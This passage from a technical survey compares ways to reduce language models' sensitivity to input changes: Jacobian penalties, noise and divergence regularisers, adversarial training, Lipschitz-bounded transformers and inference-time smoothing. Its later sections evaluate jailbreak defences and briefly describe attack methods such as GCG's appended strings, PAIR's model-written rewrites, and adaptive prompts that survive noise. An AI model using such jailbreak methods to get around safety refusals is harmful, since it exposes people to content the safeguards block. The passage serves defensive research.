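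| OPT-125M | 0.256 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.184 | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.094 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.167 | 0.163 | 0.089 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

JacHess improved both measures on every model and halved Llama 2's ECE. Cross-Hölder improved them on four models but worsened both on OPT-1.3B, even though it raised that model's GLUE average by 1.1 points. The study gives no calibration figures for the logit penalty.

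The Brier score also rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones, so a fall in it does not by itself show better calibration. If Llama 2's ECE of 0.034 were spread evenly over the bins, it would account for only about 0.001 of the Brier score of 0.167. Most of the fall to 0.089 must therefore come from better predictions. ECE measures calibration more directly, and it improved by less than two percentage points. A common remedy for overconfidence, which takes much less compute, is to divide all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. Jukić and Šnajder do not compare JacHess with this method.

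### Other penalties on hidden layers

An earlier method smoothed BERT's hidden layers without computing input derivatives. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021) adds random noise at one layer and penalises the resulting change in the layers above. For small noise, the average squared change in a layer's output is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian, as it is for the logits. The method therefore approximates a Jacobian penalty on each of those layers, and with larger noise the penalty also depends on curvature. It improved accuracy and stability when BERT was fine-tuned on few examples. The extended version, *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), adds a variant that confines the noise to directions between an input and its nearest neighbours. Jukić and Šnajder did not use this method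 as a baseline, although it needs only ordinary backpropagation.

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises each layer's sensitivity to its own input. For a fully connected layer with weight rows W_i, pre-activation values z_i and activation function φ, the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian is

Σ_i φ′(z_i)²‖W_i‖²

DREG averages this quantity over the layers. It takes little compute because it needs only values from the forward pass, but it does not account for how layers combine. If one layer passes on only the first coordinate and the next depends only on the second, the network's output never changes with its input, but DREG penalises both layers.

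Martnishn compared six options in 960 training runs across eight data sets, four activation functions and five random seeds. Average accuracy was 76.27 per cent without regularisation, 76.36 with a loss-gradient penalty, 76.55 with dropout and 76.70 with DREG. DREG's lead over the loss-gradient penalty was statistically significant, but its lead over dropout was not. Its largest advantage over the average of the other options was 1.3 points, on digits with 40 per cent of the training labels corrupted. That experiment tests resistance to wrong labels, not to changed inputs. On the two text data sets, the advantage was 0.15 and −0.02 points.

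These results provide very little evidence about transformers. The networks had two or three hidden layers and no attention, and they received each text as a single vector of 768 numbers, so the experiments neither fine-tuned a language model nor perturbed its tokens. Martnishn argues that DREG may suit modern language models because it did well with GELU, the activation function many of them use. But a shared activation function is weak evidence for this, and Martnishn acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply the formula to attention and residual connections.

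## Other ways to limit sensitivity to the input

Developers can also limit a model's sensitivity without differentiating its logits with respect to the input. They can train it to give similar outputs on clean and noisy embeddings, train it on the noise that does the most harm, or build it so that a small change in the input cannot change its outputs much.

### Comparing outputs on clean and noisy embeddings

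If every embedding coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared change in the logits is, to first order,

E‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ²‖J‖²_F

For the toy matrix J = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]] and σ = 0.1, the expected squared change in the logits is 0.01 × 14 = 0.14. Individual noise vectors can give more or less than this. For example, (0.1, −0.1) gives 0.18 and (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.10.

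Dividing the squared change by σ² therefore estimates the logit Jacobian penalty. To first order, the estimate from one noise vector has the same distribution as the estimate from one Gaussian projection of the logits, because JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The extra forward and backward pass takes about as much compute as a projection. As with finite differences, training can still use fused attention kernels, but rounding error in bfloat16 distorts the estimate when the noise is very small.

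A noisy copy also tests the model at some distance from the training example. A Jacobian penalty at x = 0 misses the step in f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π). Noise of 0.1 changes f by only 0.006, but noise of 0.5 changes it by 0.5. If the noise is large enough to reach the step, the result no longer approximates ‖J‖_F.

### How a divergence weights the Jacobian

Most methods of this kind compare probabilities instead of logits. Cheng and colleagues analysed the f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p holds the probabilities for the clean input and q those for the noisy one, an f-divergence is

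D = Σ_k p_k φ(q_k/p_k)

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Write q_k = p_k(1 + u_k). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so Σ_k p_k u_k = 0 and the linear term of the Taylor expansion vanishes. The leading term is

D ≈ (φ″(1)/2) Σ_k p_k u_k² = (φ″(1)/2) Σ_k (q_k − p_k)²/p_k

For small noise, q − p is the probability Jacobian times ε, which gives the formula that Cheng and colleagues derived. Its division by p_k seems to put the most weight on unlikely classes. But the rows of the probability Jacobian themselves contain p_k. Substituting (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J for that Jacobian and averaging over the noise gives

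E[D] ≈ (φ″(1)σ²/2) Σ_k p_k‖g_k − m‖², with m = Σ_j p_j g_j

where g_k is again row k of the logit Jacobian. Each logit now counts in proportion to its probability. This suits a text generator, where very unlikely tokens would dominate the plain logit penalty, and the formula needs no centring.

The sum equals RobustVLA's average penalty without its upper limit, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident, but more slowly than the squared loss gradient does. With two classes, it equals p_c(1 − p_c)‖g₁ − g₂‖². In the toy example, it falls from 5 at p = (0.5, 0.5) to 0.2 at (0.99, 0.01).

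Cheng and colleagues suggest that divergences did better than the Jacobian penalty on BERT because divergences take confidence into account. This is doubtful, because they penalised the Jacobian of the probabilities, which depends on confidence even more strongly. When p changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01), the squared norm of that Jacobian falls by a factor of about 640, while the divergence falls by a factor of about 25. The divergence more likely did better because it still has an effect on confident examples.

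*Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2026) shows that for small changes in the predictions, the choice of divergence matters only through the constant φ″(1). The constant is 1 for KL and ¼ for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so Jensen-Shannon with a penalty weight of 4 is locally the same as KL with a weight of 1. Cheng and colleagues tried both weights, but their HANS scores under worst-case noise were 67.7 per cent with KL and 64.6 per cent with Jensen-Shannon. The gap could be due to different effective weights, larger changes in the predictions, or chance.

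Their noise was also tiny, with a length of 0.001 per token, and the divergence shrinks with the square of that length. In the toy example, the average KL divergence would be about 0.000001, so even the largest weight they tried, 10, would add only 0.00001 to a cross-entropy of 0.69. A transformer's Jacobian may be far larger, but dropout, which BERT uses by default, could still change the output more than the noise does. If the clean and noisy passes dropped different units, the penalty would mostly train those two versions of the network to agree. Using the same dropout mask for both passes would remove this effect.

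Two methods from 2020 popularised fine-tuning with a penalty on how much predictions change when noise is added to the input embeddings. SMART, by Jiang and colleagues, penalises the symmetric KL divergence between predictions on clean embeddings and predictions under near-worst-case noise. It also penalises updates that change the model's predictions too much. R3F, by Aghajanyan and colleagues, uses random noise instead of searching for near-worst-case noise, which reduces the computation per step.

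### Searching for the worst noise

Virtual adversarial training looks for the noise of length c that most changes the model's predictions, then penalises the KL divergence that this noise causes. It compares the model with itself, so it needs no labels. Cheng and colleagues connected it to the spectral norm of the probability Jacobian, written J_p here:

c²‖J_p‖₂² ≈ max ‖J_p ε‖² ≤ max ‖q − p‖₁² ≤ 2 max KL(p, q)

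Each maximum is over noise of length c. The first inequality holds because a vector's Euclidean length is never more than ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The last is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions using their KL divergence. For the toy model with p = (0.5, 0.5) and c = 0.1, the chain is 0.025 ≤ 0.05 ≤ 0.05.

Reducing the worst-case divergence therefore limits the most that a small input change can alter the probabilities, whereas random noise reduces an average over all directions. The bound does not apply to the logits, which can change sharply with the input even where a confident model's J_p is very small. It also does not certify a trained model, because the search only approximates the maximum. Even a one-step search adds another forward and backward pass, bringing the computation to about three times that of ordinary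 training.

### Training on the worst noise found

Adversarial training computes the task loss on inputs with noise chosen to increase that loss, so it needs labels. To first order, it penalises the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. It is hard to apply to large models because searching for the noise in K steps normally requires K extra passes through the model before each weight update.

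FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts from random noise on the word embeddings, changes it over K steps, and trains the model on all K noisy versions of each example instead of only the last. At each step, one backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to both the noise and the weights. FreeLB uses the first gradient to increase the loss while keeping the noise within a fixed radius, and adds the second to a running average. After K steps, it updates the weights once with that average. An update takes about as much computation as K ordinary steps. Dropout complicates this because each mask defines a different network, and noise that raises the loss in one may not raise it in the next. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the same mask for all K steps.

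In image classification, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy by as much as 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, but it improved scores on text. FreeLB raised BERT-base's average GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The gains were largest on small data sets. On CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, RoBERTa-large's median development score over five runs rose from 67.6 to 71.1.

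### Chat models and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chat model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Training on jailbreaks helps, but finding effective ones means searching over combinations of tokens, which is slow. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) instead searches over noise added to the token embeddings. For each harmful request, it finds noise that makes a harmful reply more likely, then trains the model to give a safe reply despite the noise. A second loss term on ordinary conversations keeps the model from refusing everything.

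It is not obvious why this should work, since a jailbreak may add dozens of tokens, while the noise moves each existing embedding only slightly. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a simpler problem. A one-layer transformer without softmax reads N solved examples of a linear regression and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker may shift the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding noise of radius δ, the error under attack is at most

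O((1 + Mρ²/N²) Σ_i σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + δ⁴)) + O(1)

The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. More training noise lowers the limit, so noise on embeddings might protect against changes to the input itself. Uneven singular values raise the limit. For example, with δ = 1, the fraction is 15.1 for singular values of 2 and 0.5, but 1.4 if both are 1.25, which keeps the mean the same.

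The formula describes real chat models only loosely. Fu and Wang trained theirs with δ = 0.05, which makes δ⁴ about 0.000006, so the noise would matter only if the smallest singular value were around 0.05 or less. The fraction depends only on the size of δ relative to the embeddings, so shrinking the whole embedding matrix tenfold has the same effect as making the noise ten times larger. Jacobian penalties have another form of this scaling problem.

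Fu and Wang then added a penalty on the variance of the singular values:

β Σ_i (σ_i − σ̄)²

This complements a penalty on J. To first order, replacing token a with token b changes the logits by J_t(w_b − w_a), where w_a and w_b are their embeddings and J_t holds the columns of J for that position. The penalty on J reduces J_t, while the new penalty changes w_b − w_a. However, the new penalty does not limit the distance between token embeddings, because it is zero whenever all singular values are equal, even if they are very large.

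The tests of the method used 100 harmful requests and six attacks, four of which append a computed string to the request and two of which rewrite it. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks. The win rate, a measure of usefulness, is how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Attack success: original | Attack success: CAT | Attack success: with embedding penalty | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: with embedding penalty |
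|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made every model much harder to jailbreak but less useful. The embedding penalty left Vicuna and Mistral more useful than CAT did but allowed slightly more successful attacks, and it had the opposite effects on Llama 2 and Qwen. On Llama 3.1 and Gemma it was slightly worse on both measures, except that Llama 3.1's win rate fell by 16 points.

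These differences may not come from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in plain CAT but only 0.1 in their own version, and lighter adversarial training alone would probably preserve more usefulness. They tested β only from 0.2 upwards, so their comparison does not show the effect of the lower adversarial weight without the penalty. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which they attribute to how the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients.

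A second method from 2026, WARDEN, changes how much each attacked example counts and leaves the noise and the embeddings alone. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which minimises the largest weighted average of the losses over all weightings within a set KL divergence of equal weights. The solution gives example i a weight proportional to exp(L_i/τ), where L_i is its loss and a larger τ makes the weights more equal. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88 per cent of the weight at τ = 1 and 55 per cent at τ = 10. The better version of WARDEN recomputes τ at every step.

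The next table shows results for that version. Its last two columns give the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model answered. CAPO is similar to CAT but doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data, because its loss keeps the model close to the original.

| Model and base method | Attack success: base | Attack success: WARDEN | Harmless requests: base | Harmless requests: WARDEN |
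|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0.0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral, where attacks worked less than half as often and the model remained useful. Zephyr also appeared safer, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests. The small differences mean little, because the attack tests used only 40 harmful requests. Retraining alone can also change the result. The attack success rate was 1.3 per cent for the published CAT version of Llama 3 and 6.3 per cent for the retrained copy in the table. That gap is larger than the one between the retrained copy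 and WARDEN.

It is unclear how much of the protection comes from lower sensitivity, because CAT also trains the model to give safe replies to harmful requests. Neither set of results includes a model trained on the same replies without noise. The studies also don't penalise the logit Jacobian, so the results do not show how well such a penalty would protect against jailbreaks.

### Transformers with a built-in limit

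All the methods so far measure sensitivity at or near training examples. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead built text generators whose Lipschitz constant over all permitted inputs cannot exceed a calculated limit.

A standard transformer has no such limit. Its attention scores are products of its inputs, so their slope grows without end as the inputs grow. Newhouse and colleagues capped the size of the embeddings, divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, and removed layer normalisation. After every training step, they also reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen maximum. An ordinary residual connection outputs x + block(x), which can double a change at every layer even if the block itself never magnifies anything. They replaced it with the weighted average

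((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

for N layers, which magnifies nothing if the block does not.

They trained models with 145 million parameters on web text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
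| 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

Bounding sensitivity to the input at 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline required four times as much text and a bound of 10^264, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

The bound is so large because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. If a model has twelve layers and each block can magnify a change 256 times, the weighted average still gives a factor of 11/12 + 256/12 ≈ 22 per layer, or about 10^16 in total. Attention raises the bound further because its limit depends on the largest possible activations, which also grow from layer to layer.

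The real sensitivity can be far lower. Suppose one layer multiplies its two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer can magnify a change tenfold, so the product bound is 100. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. A global bound must also cover inputs that never occur in real text. The model with the bound of 10^264 had a largest activation of only 160 across 393,000 tokens. This suggests that it operates far from the worst case, although activations measure size, not sensitivity.

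Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on small image networks. They compared two networks with about 45 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the one with a sensitivity bound of 15.2 withstood larger perturbations than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. Because their method changes attention, normalisation and residual connections, a developer would have to train a new model instead of fine-tuning an existing one.

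Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, propose a lighter change that works with existing models. For each text, their module finds the single direction v that accounts for most of the final-layer token vectors, the rows of a matrix X, and removes it:

X ← X − Xvvᵀ

Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual with the module in place. Wang and colleagues report better resistance to attacks on eight data sets, with similar accuracy on clean text. Removing more than one direction sharply lowered accuracy on clean text. The module does not bound J. The direction v depends on the input, and when two directions are almost equally dominant, a small change to the text can make v jump from one to the other.

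### Bounds for word substitution

Limits on derivatives can be more useful when they apply to a specific set of changes, such as replacing words with near-synonyms. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, calculate two sets of limits from a layer's weights. M_ij is the largest possible slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j, and T_ijk is the largest possible second derivative with respect to coordinates j and k. Their training loss penalises the sums of both. For an input change δ, they prove that

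|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij|δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk|δ_j||δ_k|

M_ij already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the positive second term only loosens the guarantee. Curvature would help if the first term used the actual slope at x. For example, if the slope is 1 at x and at most 4 anywhere, and the curvature is at most 2, then for a change of 0.5 the slope limit alone gives a bound of 2, the paper's formula gives 2.25, and the version with the actual slope gives 0.75. Any benefit of penalising T must therefore come from its effect on training.

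The experiments used convolutional and recurrent networks, not transformers. For the recurrent networks, Bouri and colleagues computed the curvature limits only for the last step in each reading direction, so the limits do not cover the whole path from an earlier word to the answer.

Their main result is on Yahoo! Answers, a task of sorting questions into ten topics, where a convolutional network classified 90.7 per cent of texts correctly under one particular attack. They call this figure "certified robust accuracy", but it covers only that attack and 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly beforehand. The network's accuracy on all clean texts was 63.3 per cent, compared with 72.6 after ordinary training. If the 1,000 texts were representative of those it classifies correctly, it would classify about 57 per cent of all texts correctly under the attack.

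That figure makes it hard to compare the new method with their earlier one, which penalises only M and has a reported accuracy of 67.3 per cent under the same attack. If the 67.3 per cent too counts only texts that the network first classified correctly, it corresponds to 49 per cent of all texts and the new method is better, but if it counts all texts, the older method is better. The paper's definition supports the first reading. However, all the other methods score below their clean accuracy under attack, while ten of the new method's twelve scores are above its clean accuracy, so the methods may not share the same denominator.

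### Averaging over noise at inference

Noise can also protect a model after training. If a function outputs a probability, averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the input gives a function whose slope is at most about 0.4/σ in any direction, however steep the original is. For image classifiers, this bound has been used to certify that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the averaged answer.

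Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested a method called RESTA on chat models in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. RESTA uses smoothing but doesn't certify robustness. It makes ten noisy copies of the embeddings of the user's prompt. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and the most common prediction is added to the reply. After twenty tokens, the model continues from the clean prompt and the reply so far. RESTA smooths only the first tokens on the reasoning that a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

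A 150-token reply then takes 20 × 10 + 130 = 330 token computations, 2.2 times the usual number. For a 1,000-token reply, the factor is 1.18. The model must also process the ten noisy prompts, though it can do so in parallel.

Hase and colleagues used ready-made jailbreaks. GCG appends a computed string to the request, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite it, and RS combines a hand-written template with random search. AlpacaEval and IFEval measure how well the model follows ordinary instructions.

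| Model and attack | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
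| Vicuna-13B, RS | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Vicuna-13B, RS | RESTA | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, RS | None | 69% | 51% | 38.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, RS | RESTA | 0% | 48.9% | 36.8% |

RESTA worked best against GCG, whose computed strings probably depend on exact tokens. It was less effective against PAIR, which uses persuasive prompts written in ordinary sentences, because noise that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves the persuasion. The tested prompts were ready-made, but an attacker who knew about the defence could search for prompts that survive the noise.

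The σ values for GCG and PAIR refer to noise that only lengthens or shortens each embedding. Noise in all directions reduced GCG's success at much smaller σ, from 0.01 to 0.04. Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120 coordinates, so σ = 0.04 still moves each embedding by a distance of about 2.9. The slope limit of 0.4/σ does not apply to noise that changes only an embedding's length, because that noise does not smooth the model in other directions.

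### The methods compared

In the table, the costs are for training unless stated otherwise, and "near" means within the chosen noise radius.

| Method | Output controlled | Region covered | Extra cost | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Jacobian penalty | Slope of the logits | The training inputs themselves | About double the computation, with second derivatives | Small, mixed gains on models of up to 7 billion parameters |
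| Comparison under random noise | Average change in the probabilities | Typical points near training inputs | About double | Better than ordinary training in all nine BERT tests |
| Comparison under worst-case noise | Largest change found in the probabilities | Worst points found near training inputs | About triple with a one-step search | Better than ordinary training in eight of nine BERT tests |
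| FreeLB | Task loss | Points along an attack near training inputs | K times the computation for K attack steps | GLUE average up 1.1 points for BERT-base and 0.3 for RoBERTa-large |
| Continuous adversarial training | Preference for safe over harmful replies | Worst points found near harmful training prompts | Several attack steps per harmful prompt | Far fewer successful jailbreaks, often with a large loss of usefulness |
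| Enforced Lipschitz bound | Largest possible change in the logits | All permitted inputs | A new model, and four times the text to match the baseline | 145 million parameters, no attacks on text |
| S-GBT | Slope and curvature of a layer | All inputs that the layer is assumed to receive | Limits calculated from the weights | None on transformers |
| RESTA | First twenty tokens of the reply | Random points near the user's prompt | None in training, 2.2 times the token computations for a 150-token reply | Fewer successful ready-made jailbreaks on two chat models |
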